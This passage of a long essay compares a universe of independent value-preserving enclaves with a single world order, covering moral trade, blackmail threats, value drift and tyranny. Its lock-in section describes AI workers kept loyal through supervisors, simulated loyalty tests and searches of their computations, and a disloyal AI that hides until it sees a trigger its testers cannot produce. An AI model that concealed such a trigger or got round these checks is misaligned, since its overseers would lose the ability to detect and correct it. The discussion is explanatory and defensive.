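Even a perfect hybrid would only double what each of two enclaves gets. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor note that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

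Having similar values can make a bargain harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but serve different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have no way to worship both gods at once, but either could probably find something to trade with Claudia. A thousand enclaves descended from one expansionist religion might therefore have less to trade with each other than a thousand enclaves with almost nothing in common.

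Growing richer may also reduce the scope for bargains. Someone who becomes a billion times richer soon has enough food and comfort, and spends the rest on things they can never have enough of, such as monuments or copies of themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a bargain now might give many people most of what they want, but that the same people would be much harder to satisfy once very rich. Long competition could have a similar effect if the enclaves that end up with the most resources are the ones that always wanted more.

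### Trade as a route to a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the future could be nearly as good as possible. They assume that very few futures would be that good, and they doubt that most people will both discover what is best and choose to pursue it, even with advice from machines far wiser than any human. They put more hope in a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, that pays people who care less to help bring about what is best. For example, if most people were indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, but treating those minds well cost little, the people who did care could pay everyone else to do it.

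How much a minority could achieve depends on what is good. If a limited amount of resources can produce nearly all possible value, a small group could have enough to produce it. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, the group has to compete for them with everyone else who has unlimited wants. One guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. So if one person in a thousand were altruistic, altruists would be about 1 per cent of the people competing for distant galaxies, and the other 99 per cent would want something else.

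Several things could also prevent trade from helping. Humanity could go extinct, or competition could determine the future before anyone chose it. False but very persuasive ideas could take over, or an early decision could lock in a bad outcome. If only a few people hold power, there may be no one to bargain for the best values. A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value highly but a minority does. Enclaves have an advantage here because a majority in one cannot ban anything in another.

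MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through arguments like these, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### How a threat turns gains into losses

The danger that most worries Moorhouse and MacAskill is a threat to create something that another group hates. Take the two enclaves that want bliss and freedom, and suppose that a hybrid has raised each from 50 per cent of what it wants to 80. The bliss enclave also hates suffering, wherever it happens, and considers it 100 times as bad as the same amount of resources spent on bliss is good. The freedom enclave doesn't care about suffering. It could then use a threat to get more than its share:

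1. It commits itself to filling 0.5 per cent of all resources with suffering unless the bliss enclave gives way. This would cost the freedom enclave almost nothing.
2. The bliss enclave works out what refusing would cost. The suffering would take away 100 × 0.5, or 50 points, and leave it with about 30. Before the two enclaves made their bargain, it had 50.
3. Ending the bargain would not help. The bliss enclave would go back to 50 points, and the suffering would reduce that to zero.
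4. It could pay by letting the freedom enclave rebuild 60 per cent of their shared societies for freedom alone. That would leave it with 32 points, slightly better than refusing but much worse than if it had never met the freedom enclave. It would also have shown everyone else that threats work.
5. If it refuses and the freedom enclave carries out the threat, both lose, and the universe contains an enormous amount of suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake.

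A small number of such threats could outweigh everything good in the universe. If enclaves spend a fraction t of all resources on carrying out threats, and a bad use of resources counts k times as heavily as a good one, then

value of the future = (1 − t) − k × t.

*Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which t is 1 per cent. If k is 1, the future has 98 per cent of its possible value. If k is 100, its value is slightly below zero.

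Defence dominance would not prevent this blackmail, because the blackmailer could create the suffering on its own territory, behind borders its victim couldn't break through. An enclave that cares only about its own way of life, as the festival enclave might, has little to fear. The enclaves most at risk are those that care strongly about what happens everywhere. They may also be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

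The tools that make bargains possible also help blackmailers. A machine that can bind an enclave to keep a promise forever can bind it to carry out a threat. Enclaves also have to reveal what they care about in order to trade, so blackmailers can learn where they are vulnerable.

Enclaves could outlaw threats, but it is hard to define what the law should forbid. Offering to close farms for a price is a moral trade if the enclave has always farmed animals, but extortion if it built the farms so that others would pay to close them. The farms may look identical in both cases, so a court would have to know what the enclave would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that current blackmail laws still permit some very harmful threats. They are unsure whether everyone would accept a stricter system or whether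 it would last.

An enclave could instead adopt a well-known policy of never giving in. A blackmailer who believed this would gain nothing from a threat, but one who doubted it or had already made an irreversible commitment might still go ahead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite a 2018 proposal by Tobias Baumann called surrogate goals. An enclave would come to hate something harmless, such as a particular useless object, as much as it hates suffering. Blackmailers could then threaten to make the object instead of causing suffering, and carrying out the threat would produce only useless objects. This works only if the blackmailers believe that the enclave really hates the object. It also requires the enclave to change its values slightly in order to protect them.

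Researchers have published little about any of these remedies, partly because discussing threats could encourage people to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing threats is worth a great deal of effort, even if it takes a lot of resources.

### Goods that many enclaves want and none will pay for alone

Enclaves with very different main goals may still share some minor ones. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much, so anyone acting alone chooses simulations. If they all switched to happy civilisations, each would lose one galaxy of simulations and gain a million galaxies of happy civilisations, each worth a thousandth as much to them. Everyone would be a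 thousand times better off by their own standards.

They call such things moral public goods, meaning things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. Relief for people in poor countries is a present-day example. Enclaves might want to protect a region of wilderness or prevent suffering in systems that nobody looks after. If each of n enclaves values the shared good at a fraction m of its own projects, they all gain by switching when

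m × n > 1.

A thousand enclaves would therefore gain if each valued the shared good more than 0.1 per cent as much as its own projects. Unlike the search for a hybrid, this works well among enclaves with unlimited wants, and better as the number of enclaves grows.

But each enclave would do even better if only the others contributed. Suppose that m is 1 per cent and each of a thousand enclaves has one unit to spend. If all of them contribute, each gets 10 units of value. An enclave that keeps its unit while the other 999 contribute gets 10.99. If every enclave reasons this way, they all keep their units and each gets only 1.

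The enclaves could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough of them join. If it requires everyone, a single stubborn or confused enclave can block it. If it requires 90 per cent, each enclave may hope to be one of those that don't pay. Forethought models the 90 per cent version for a thousand people who value the shared good at 1 per cent of their private ones. If the contract takes effect, each signatory pays $1 and receives about $9 of value, but this happens only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001 per cent of their private ones, each signatory would receive $900 of value for $1, but the chance of success is about 0.001 per cent.

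In this model everyone decides once, at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. Enclaves that could negotiate for centuries might do better. The three authors have spent less time on agreements with several rounds, but they point out that advanced technology could create a new way to avoid paying. An enclave that expected a contract to fund a shared good could edit its members so that they no longer cared about that good. It would then have no reason to sign, and the others might pay without it. If every enclave did this to save money, nobody would fund the good, and a value they had all shared would disappear.

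Cooperation might also be possible without a contract. Some people treat their own choices as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will choose, even minds they can never contact. If such a person keeps their resources for themselves, they expect those other minds to do the same, so they have no reason to hope that others will contribute to shared goods. Enclaves that reasoned this way might fund such goods without enforcement, but this depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how similar the minds are.

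Other assumptions about what people want change the result. If people always give a fixed share of their income to shared causes, as many seem to do today, cooperation doesn't increase the total they give. And if people value each extra bit of private spending less than the last and can't cooperate, dividing resources among more owners can leave less for shared goods, because each owner satisfies their own wants first. A single owner of everything would soon have little use for more private luxury and could spend the rest on what everyone values. Cooperation could also fund things that some enclaves find terrible, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

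Governments now solve the problem with compulsory taxes. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor tentatively favour spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. They warn against a future of millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute. Enclaves could accept a common tax and still run their internal affairs, but each would sometimes have to pay for projects its members disliked.

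## How values change inside an enclave

The festival enclave could give up its festivals even if it had perfect defences, honest trading partners and undisputed title to its star. Its children might find them dull. Its members might upgrade their minds and lose interest, or come to prefer the songs a neighbour sends with its telescope designs. The machines that run the economy might stop providing for holidays that only people enjoy. None of these changes requires a faster-growing rival, so secure borders would not prevent them.

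### Children and upgrades

A human community replaces nearly all its members every century. According to Bostrom, a population can keep its values only if its members never die and never change their preferences, or if they pass those preferences on almost undiluted. If some people stop sharing the original values, at least as many others have to adopt them.

That balance is hard to achieve. Suppose 99 per cent of an enclave loves festivals, and 1 per cent of the festival lovers' children in each generation do not. Because dissenters are so few, 99 per cent of their children would have to become festival lovers to keep the proportions steady. If none did, festival lovers would make up about 36 per cent of the enclave after 100 generations.

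Longer lives would slow the turnover, but it is unclear how much this would help preserve values. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a paper on whether advanced AI could make values permanent, cites conflicting evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

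Digital minds need not age, but even a perfect copy starts to change as soon as it runs. Bostrom points out that learning, new ideas, upgrades and combining parts of different minds can all alter a mind in ways nobody predicted. For example, a member who buys a perfect memory might find that every festival now feels like a repeat.

Designers might be able to build minds with more stable goals than ours. Human goals shift with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such shifts helped our ancestors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could avoid building in these shifts. But most goals depend on other concepts, and the meaning of a concept can change as a mind learns. For example, an enclave committed to protecting the family would eventually have to decide whether a woman and 500 copies of her count as a family.

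### Drift without competition

Hanson uses the term cultural drift for change in a society's norms that natural selection no longer corrects. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver corrects errors quickly enough for the speed and the bends. Selection corrects a culture's errors if there are many different cultures, the badly adapted ones die out, and neither the environment nor the cultures themselves change too fast.

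By his account, all this held three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change, and when one went astray, war, famine or disease soon destroyed it and another took its place. Since then most of them have merged, first into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single elite world culture. Cultures now rarely die, the economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms.

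Hanson worries about norms and marks of status, which people find hard to change unless those around them change too. He exempts technology and business methods, which one person or firm can change alone. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces this distinction to an analogy with biology, in which selection between species matters more than selection within them.

Trade could make the enclaves' values more alike, since much of what they would exchange is songs, news and ideas. Years of delay between messages would probably keep them more varied than countries that share an internet. But if defence is much easier than attack, no neighbour could replace an enclave whose norms had stopped working, so failing norms would no longer be corrected that way. If every four adults had only three children, an enclave of a million people would shrink to one person in about 48 generations,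 even with its defences intact.

However, members would often not think that the changes Hanson calls maladaptive are bad. He lists more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war and work, among the likely results of drift. A culture is maladaptive in his sense if the people who hold it will dwindle and disappear, however well they live in the meantime. Selection would correct the festival enclave's falling birth rate, but it might also remove the festivals.

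Insular groups are a partial exception to the merging of cultures. The Amish and the strictly observant Jews known as Haredim have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, their numbers would grow nearly 33,000-fold in three centuries. Hanson's straightforward projection is that such groups would come to dominate the world, then become rich and alike themselves and start to drift again.

Digital minds would probably face much stronger selection. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects free copying to push their wages down to subsistence, where poverty and war could kill off cultures as they once did. He is less sure whether their cultures would be varied enough for selection to work. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism among AIs could end drift, unless people love AIs enough to shield them from markets or fear them enough to tie them to human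 culture. This solution should alarm anyone who wants to protect festivals, because it depends on the kind of competition that Bostrom fears would eliminate play and art.

### Institutions that no longer need their members

An enclave's own government and firms could also stop serving its members. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep institutions on their side in two ways. The first is by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is by doing the work, paying taxes and obeying most laws without being forced, since an institution that neglects people badly enough loses this cooperation and stops functioning. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

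In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If machines did the work, most of that income would go to others, and firms would produce what the new recipients wanted. A government funded by taxes on automated firms would lose little revenue if its citizens stopped co-operating. Secure borders would not prevent these changes, because firms inside the enclave would still compete and still gain by replacing people.

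Culture has had a similar safeguard. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If machines came to write, select and read most of what circulates, ideas could spread because machines can process them easily, regardless of their effect on people. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out the same character in other companies' systems. Sydney became part of the culture without anyone intending it, though it did little harm.

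Losing influence in one area makes it harder for members to defend their influence in others. They might try to use the state to protect their jobs, or use public opinion to protect the state, but firms that profit from replacing people could spend those profits on lobbying and persuasion.

The loss could be relative or absolute. The paper compares people's position after a relative loss to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate traditional work and strengthened ties between tribes, but these cultures remain marginal in the states around them. The festival enclave could similarly hold better festivals than ever, perhaps with perfect fidelity to tradition, while machines decided nearly everything else and the festivals' share of the enclave's resources collapsed. In an absolute loss, machines would outbid people for land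 and energy until people struggled to meet their basic needs.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise against it. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. A backlash could therefore come well before machines can replace anyone.

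This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their power without resisting, and an enclave founded to protect a way of life should notice the danger sooner than most. But a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers' labor. Members would have to secure their control of the machines, through ownership or law, while they could still halt the economy by striking.

### Safety pacts

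Bostrom suggests that people could use safety pacts to protect themselves from their own upgrades. Before modifying your mind, you give someone you trust the power to undo the change if they believe you would not have approved of it beforehand. A digital mind could appoint a copy of itself, which would stay unmodified, watch the upgraded version for an agreed period, and then either accept the result or restore the original.

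The pact works only if the overseer can recognise a bad change, the change appears before the period ends, and the overseer actually controls the hardware. It is also less reliable over a long series of upgrades than for a single one. Suppose each upgrade makes a member care 1 per cent less about festivals, and each new overseer is a copy of the previous version. No overseer sees a change worth reversing, but after 100 upgrades only about 37 per cent of the original attachment is left.

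Keeping the first version as permanent overseer would expose the cumulative change, but it might not understand the hundredth version's reasoning. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a good decision can easily sound terrible to someone who hears only a summary. An overseer that knows much less than the version it oversees has to either trust judgements it cannot follow or block nearly everything.

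### Storing, consulting and enforcing values

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how a whole institution could keep its values for millions of years. It argues only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or good. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

The institution would first store its values as complete minds, because a written constitution leaves too much out. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of new technology, but an emulated founder could answer such questions. Error correction protects the stored mind and its reasoning by running each step on several separate machines and taking the most common result. If each of five machines independently errs 1 per cent of the time, a majority errs about once in 100,000 steps. The number of machines needed for each step grows with the logarithm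 of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only doubles the machines needed for each one.

Whenever a new dilemma came up, the institution would reload the stored mind, much as founders could reload the AI that enforces their constitution. The institution would tell different copies the facts in different orders, let them advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer. If their verdicts depended on which argument they heard first, something other than the original values would be determining those verdicts.

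Other AIs would carry out the verdicts. The institution would often reset them to a tested state. Those whose jobs required long experience would work under supervisors who saw less of the material and could veto dangerous actions. Testers would also put copies of each worker through simulated crises that the copies could not tell from real ones, and use tools to search the worker's internal computations for disloyal plans.

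The weak point of voting is that it removes only independent errors. If c is the chance that one argument misleads every copy, and e the chance that a majority goes wrong independently, then

chance of a wrong verdict ≈ c + e.

Adding copies reduces e but not c. If c is 0.1 per cent, a million judges are hardly better than five. Identical minds are especially likely to fall for the same argument, and briefing them differently only partly solves this.

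Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that behaves perfectly until it sees a signal it can recognise but its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues would put the AI under supervision whenever such an unusual input appeared, or rely on reading its thoughts, which may or may not be possible with future systems.

The scheme also depends on someone learning to give AIs the intended goals. According to the paper, this is easier for an institution with no rivals, because it can use slow and expensive AIs that it understands thoroughly. An enclave with competitors could keep using such AIs only if nobody could displace it, so defence dominance may matter as much for its internal stability as for its borders.

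The institution's goals might also conflict. Suppose the founders told it to stay in power, obey the members and leave their beliefs alone. If new technology led the members to want a different government, the institution would have to break one of these instructions.

If an argument kept unsettling the judges, the institution could build simple AIs to recognise it and keep it away from everyone else. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or even all technological progress. The authors are confident that information can be stored and that a dominant institution could defend itself, but less confident that drift can be prevented. They still think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

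### Closing the border to ideas

An enclave could also try to keep unwelcome ideas out. In the stratified utopia described earlier, Nardo puts firewalls between the ordinary societies near Earth and the stranger ones farther away. People might find it hard to care about a village festival if they knew what was happening in the next galaxy. Outsiders could change members' values by offering trades or arguments, or just by making their own existence known.

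History supports the worry that outside contact can erode a society's values. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan suppressed guns almost completely during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A well-defended enclave could ignore military threats, but anyone inside with a receiver could still learn that its neighbours were happier.

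A firewall deprives an enclave of much of the benefit of trade, because most of what it can buy from other stars is information. Hanson likewise expects that dividing the world into insular groups would slow cultural drift but greatly reduce innovation. The enclave could still trade titles to territory through a few trusted officials, but it would have to invent for itself much of what its neighbours already knew.

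A digital enclave could avoid part of this problem with a quarantine. A few copies of its members would read an imported book, and others would test whether the readers' values had changed. The rest would see the book only if the tests found no change. The testers would catch only changes they know how to look for. The enclave would also have to reset any reader whom the book persuaded. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, but leave open whether the same is true of AIs.

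Whoever runs the firewall also decides what members know about their alternatives. Nardo grants that this seems unjust to people who never find out that they could have lived better lives elsewhere. He proposes moving them to another society when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. He would not revive anyone who believes that death should be final. Another option is to copy people during their lives, so that one version stays and the other leaves. Either way, the people who kept the facts from a member would have to judge what that member would want after learning them.

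### Leaving when someone else owns the computer

Most political models of enclaves rely on a right to leave. That right has to cover much more for digital minds than for biological humans, because a digital mind may run on hardware owned by the government it wants to escape, while a human can at least try to walk to an embassy.

A host can keep a mind from leaving by pausing it before it asks to go or by editing out its wish to leave. The edited mind will sincerely tell any inspector that it is happy where it is. To detect the edit, someone outside the host's control would need an earlier copy of the mind to compare it with.

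Copying also complicates the right to leave. If the host transmits a copy of someone and keeps the original running, the original is still a captive even though the copy is free. A real right to leave would have to require the host to release or delete every version left behind, as the person leaving preferred. No inspector could be sure that the host had not hidden a backup.

Loyalty tests would make members afraid to use their right to leave. The tests in *AGI and Lock-in* depend on the subject not knowing whether a situation is real, so a member offered passage out might reasonably suspect a trap and refuse. One who accepted could not be certain that the new home wasn't a simulation on the old host's computers. A mind sent to another star also can't run until someone there supplies a computer and energy.

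An outside authority could keep its own computers inside each enclave, store a recent copy of every resident there, and ask each copy in private whether it wants to leave. This would give members a much better chance of leaving. But it would also open a hole in the firewall and give the authority the same power over the copies that the host has over the originals.

Some hosts would resist letting people leave for security reasons. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution may have to stop people from leaving for unclaimed space, where they could build a rival. It has less need to do so once it controls all the territory within reach. Hosts might therefore let people go more readily after every star has an owner, but by then emigrants could leave only if another owner agreed to take them.

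### Whether values should stay fixed

Even if an enclave could preserve its values perfectly, doing so might be bad. Bostrom thinks that preventing every unwanted change could require a completely static society, with no personal experiments and no reorganisation, and he finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. A society that had fixed its values three hundred years ago might still keep slaves. Hanson argues that we should let digital minds' values change about as much as human values would have changed without them, even if the change happens sooner.

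One reason to guard values is that reflection has no neutral procedure. Nardo quotes MacAskill, who asks how much weight to give first intuitions against simplicity, and how far people should let an argument move them from where they started. Different answers can lead the same person to different values. Nardo also quotes a thought experiment in which Carlsmith imagines a vastly wiser version of himself who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The wiser Carlsmith can't explain why, and he thinks the result probably isn't conscious. The present Carlsmith is drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, and it is hard to say that he would be wrong to choose it. Some commitments, such as protecting one's family, may also include refusing to reason one's way out of them.

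Reflection could also reduce diversity. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that all institutions that took philosophy seriously might end up behaving similarly, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. In that case, only enclaves that had stopped reflecting would remain different.

They suggest that an institution could be stable against all sources of change except those it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would let an enclave resist erosion without ruling out moral growth, but the details are hard to work out when minds can be copied. In an enclave of a thousand voters, one member who made a thousand copies could win any election, so the enclave would need rules on which copies may vote.

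An enclave can correct a mistaken change in its values more easily than a mistaken refusal to change them. It can keep copies of its earlier members and ask them later whether the change was wrong, while an enclave that forbids its members to question its values may never discover the mistake. This favours openness to change, provided the enclave changes slowly enough to turn back. But the changed members may no longer care what their predecessors think, so before it begins to change, the enclave would have to guarantee that the copies will be heard later.

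## Enclaves compared with a singleton

A singleton could guarantee many things that enclaves would struggle to guarantee for themselves. It could divide the unclaimed stars before anyone raced for them, punish blackmailers and make sure every digital mind was free to leave its host. But if it did something terrible, nobody could stop it.

### What a singleton could do

Bostrom argues that any singleton, from a world republic to a shared moral code, could solve global coordination problems. It could end arms races, which are expensive even if nobody fights, and prevent the kind of rush into space that Hanson compares to a wildfire. If it existed before a great breakthrough, it could share the benefits. Without it, one state or small group might use the breakthrough to take everything. A singleton could also prevent harmful evolution by changing which traits help a group to multiply.

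One way to do this would be to limit growth. If no enclave could grow by more than 2 per cent a year, the festival enclave could spend a third of its income on festivals and still keep its share. Its neighbour could no longer reinvest that third of its own income and would have to spend it on something else. Nobody would have to judge which ways of life deserved help. The limit would slow everyone's expansion, but with no rivals to race, they would lose very little even from a million-year delay.

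A singleton doesn't have to make everyone alike. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, which contains people with conflicting goals, and suggests that a machine singleton might increase diversity on purpose if that served its goals. He thinks people too readily picture a singleton as a huge human bureaucracy that is rigid, wasteful and always seeking more power. Only some singletons would be like that. Competition can also destroy diversity, so a singleton that restrained competition could end up with more ways of life than an enclave universe with no rules.

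Bostrom considers it more likely than not that our descendants will eventually form a singleton. People have organised themselves in ever larger groups, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. Better surveillance could help complete this trend, though cryptography might work against it. Assadi describes the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

### A tyranny with no neighbours

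Caplan examines the worst kind of singleton, a totalitarian one, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to remake human nature by turning people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. A totalitarian singleton might therefore remain brutal even if nothing threatened its power.

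The main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. A regime that lets its future leaders learn from free countries may lose their loyalty, but one that isolates them falls dangerously behind. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are political movement towards world government and technologies that solve the problem of succession. A digital dictator who never aged would need no successor, and officials in a singleton would have no free neighbours to envy.

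In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become the excuse for creating one. *Singleton*, a forum post on the risks and benefits of world government, accepts that a single government would make most of the largest risks easier to manage, but counts a stable tyranny backed by mass surveillance as a risk of similar size. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from 80,000 Hours, gives the problem lower priority than some others because several unlikely steps would have to happen, starting with a regime gaining control of a large part of the world. A singleton founded to protect people's values would already have that control, which would remove one obstacle for a future tyrant.

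Enclaves can be tyrannies too. If each of ten enclaves independently had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, the chance that at least one did would be 40 per cent, but the chance that all ten did would be about one in ten trillion. Free societies would almost certainly survive somewhere, even if they couldn't help the people trapped elsewhere.

### Mistakes with nobody outside to correct them

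A singleton could also fail without being cruel. Bostrom points out that when one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that something better is possible. None of this can happen if the same system covers everything. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people who suffered under a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". Sandberg warns in *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age* that a singleton whose values were only subtly bad might lose most of the future's value.

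Fear makes such mistakes harder to correct. Caplan observes that people under totalitarian rule avoid reporting bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An isolated dictator would face no foreign invasion, but officials might be just as reluctant to report that a dangerous experiment was going wrong.

Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that a world government might decay. Large software systems accumulate so many connections between their parts that every change becomes difficult, and eventually someone replaces them. Legal codes become tangled in the same way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. A world government would have no competitor ready to replace it. Hanson also cites nuclear power, where strict, globally coordinated regulation has raised costs and held back the industry.

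The evidence that civilisations decay with age is mixed. When Sandberg fitted survival curves to historical civilisations, their risk of collapse seemed roughly constant regardless of age. Hanson later cited a 2023 study by Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Even a constant risk would be a serious problem for a singleton. At 1 per cent per century, the singleton would last about 10,000 years on average, and competition could then start again among whatever powers replaced it.

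A world government that worked well could be more dangerous than one that decayed. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers one that adopted futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. A competent government with bad values worries him most. Decay at least limits how thoroughly a bad ruler can carry out a plan, but an enforcer meant to last for billions of years would have to be competent, so decay would not limit it in this way.

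### Ruling across light years

Nobody could govern a galaxy by sending orders from a capital. If a settlement 50,000 light years from the capital broke the law, the news would take 50,000 years to reach the capital, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would take another 100,000 years to reach the settlement. Settlements in other galaxy groups will eventually be out of contact.

Bostrom replies that settlers could be built to obey certain basic laws. A singleton could build them this way before any ships left. Each ship might also carry copies of the same judges, who would probably give the same verdict as judges in the capital if they knew the same facts. The singleton would then consist of a design that every settlement shared, and would no longer need a capital.

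That design would have to be extremely reliable. If each of a million settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the law in a given million years, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 per cent. If the rebels expanded without restraint, their neighbours would need the strength and the legal authority to contain them.

Settlements in the same galaxy could meet or exchange messages from time to time and correct any differences in their versions of the law. Those that had lost contact could remain united only by never changing the law, so any mistake in the original would remain. And since the judges would all be copies, a single bad argument could mislead them all.

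### One founder or ten

Suppose that any power able to found a lasting order has a 30 per cent chance of having good values. A singleton then has a 30 per cent chance of using everything well and a 70 per cent chance of using nothing well. Ten equal and independent enclaves would also use 30 per cent of resources well on average, but

chance that none is good = 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3 per cent.

If value rises in proportion to resources, the enclaves and the singleton are equally good on average. Anyone who thinks a small good region would achieve most of what matters should prefer the enclaves. But if a single bad enclave could ruin everything, through threats or a universe-wide disaster, the enclaves would be a much worse choice, because the chance that all ten are good is about six in a million.

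Competition lowers the expected share held by good enclaves. If they grow more slowly and each ends up half as large as a bad one, that share falls from 30 to 19 per cent. If each ends up a thousandth as large, it falls to 0.05 per cent. A good singleton has no rivals, so it can devote as many resources as it likes to its values without losing its share.

Trade between enclaves can raise the expected share of resources put to good use. Suppose each bad enclave cares only about the tenth of its territory nearest home and would sell the rest for almost nothing. If at least one enclave was good, it could buy nearly all of this land, raising the expected share to about 90 per cent. A singleton that also cared only about the nearest tenth would have nobody to sell the rest to, and most of its territory might go to waste. Trade would help much less if the bad enclaves wanted as much territory as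 they could get.

The 3 per cent figure also depends on the founders making independent mistakes. Ten powers that relied on the same AI company, or on the same flawed theory of ethics, might all go wrong together. Let c be the chance that a common cause gives all ten the same outcome, which is still good 30 per cent of the time. Then

chance that none is good = 0.7c + 0.028 × (1 − c).

If c is one half, this is about 36 per cent. The average share is still 30 per cent, but the enclaves have lost much of their advantage as insurance.

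| Assumption about the ten enclaves | Expected share used well | Chance that none is good |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 30% | 3% |
| Good ones end up half as large as bad ones | 19% | 3% |
| Good ones end up a thousandth as large | 0.05% | 3% |
| Bad ones sell nine tenths of their territory | 90% | 3% |
| Even chance of a shared outcome | 30% | 36% |
| For comparison, one singleton | 30% | 70% |

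The founders' chances may also depend on which kind of order they expect. If every AI developer believes that the first to succeed will control the future permanently, each has a strong reason to neglect safety to win. A developer who expects to share the world with many others would lose less by finishing second. With many enclaves, people could also learn from the first flawed systems and build better ones, whereas a singleton has to be right the first time. But a singleton that people created slowly, after long and open debate, might have a chance much higher than 30 per cent.

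Perhaps nobody will get to choose between enclaves and a singleton. Suppose a leading power has 30 per cent of the world's strength and seven others have 10 per cent each. The leader could beat any one of them but not four together, and rivals who understand this will ally against it. If the leader doubled its strength every month and the others every two months, it would outmatch all seven combined in about two and a half months, so the alliance would have to form before then. Safeguards that prevented a malicious AI from taking over would also stop a benevolent one, so they could make an enclave universe more likely.

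### When nearly right is not good enough

The calculation also assumes that founders' values are either good or bad. But suppose one power wants as much happiness as possible, and another wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible. On Earth they would support most of the same hospitals. With a galaxy each, the first might create countless simple minds in unchanging bliss, and the second might create minds whose only desire is that one plus one equal two. Each could find the other's galaxy almost worthless. Value fragility is the idea that slightly different values, pursued to the extreme, usually lead to worlds this different.

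If value is this fragile, a founder's chance of having good enough values might be 1 per cent instead of 30 per cent. Ten independent enclaves would then have a 90 per cent chance of including no good ones. A thousand enclaves would almost certainly include some, but the good ones would together start with only about 1 per cent of the resources.

Many people feel that dividing power would help even if nobody with power shared their exact values, but it isn't obvious why. A universe where ten powers each make a different useless object is no better than one where a single power makes the same useless object everywhere. Perhaps powers that constantly deal with one another would never push their own values to the extreme. They might also care at least a little about what others want, and in a rich universe even a little concern could benefit others a great deal. But a singleton could care about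 others too, so whether powerful agents care may matter more than how many of them there are.

Value fragility is far from certain. It is most plausible for agents that pursue ever more of one thing without limit. An agent with many different wants, most of which take few resources to satisfy, is less likely to create a world that others find worthless.

The mere belief that value is fragile could lead to war. A power that expects its rivals to waste the universe has much to gain by becoming a singleton, and its rivals have the same reason to strike first. Guaranteeing every power a share would make attacking less tempting, because each could be sure of getting part of what it wanted.

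### Rules without a ruler

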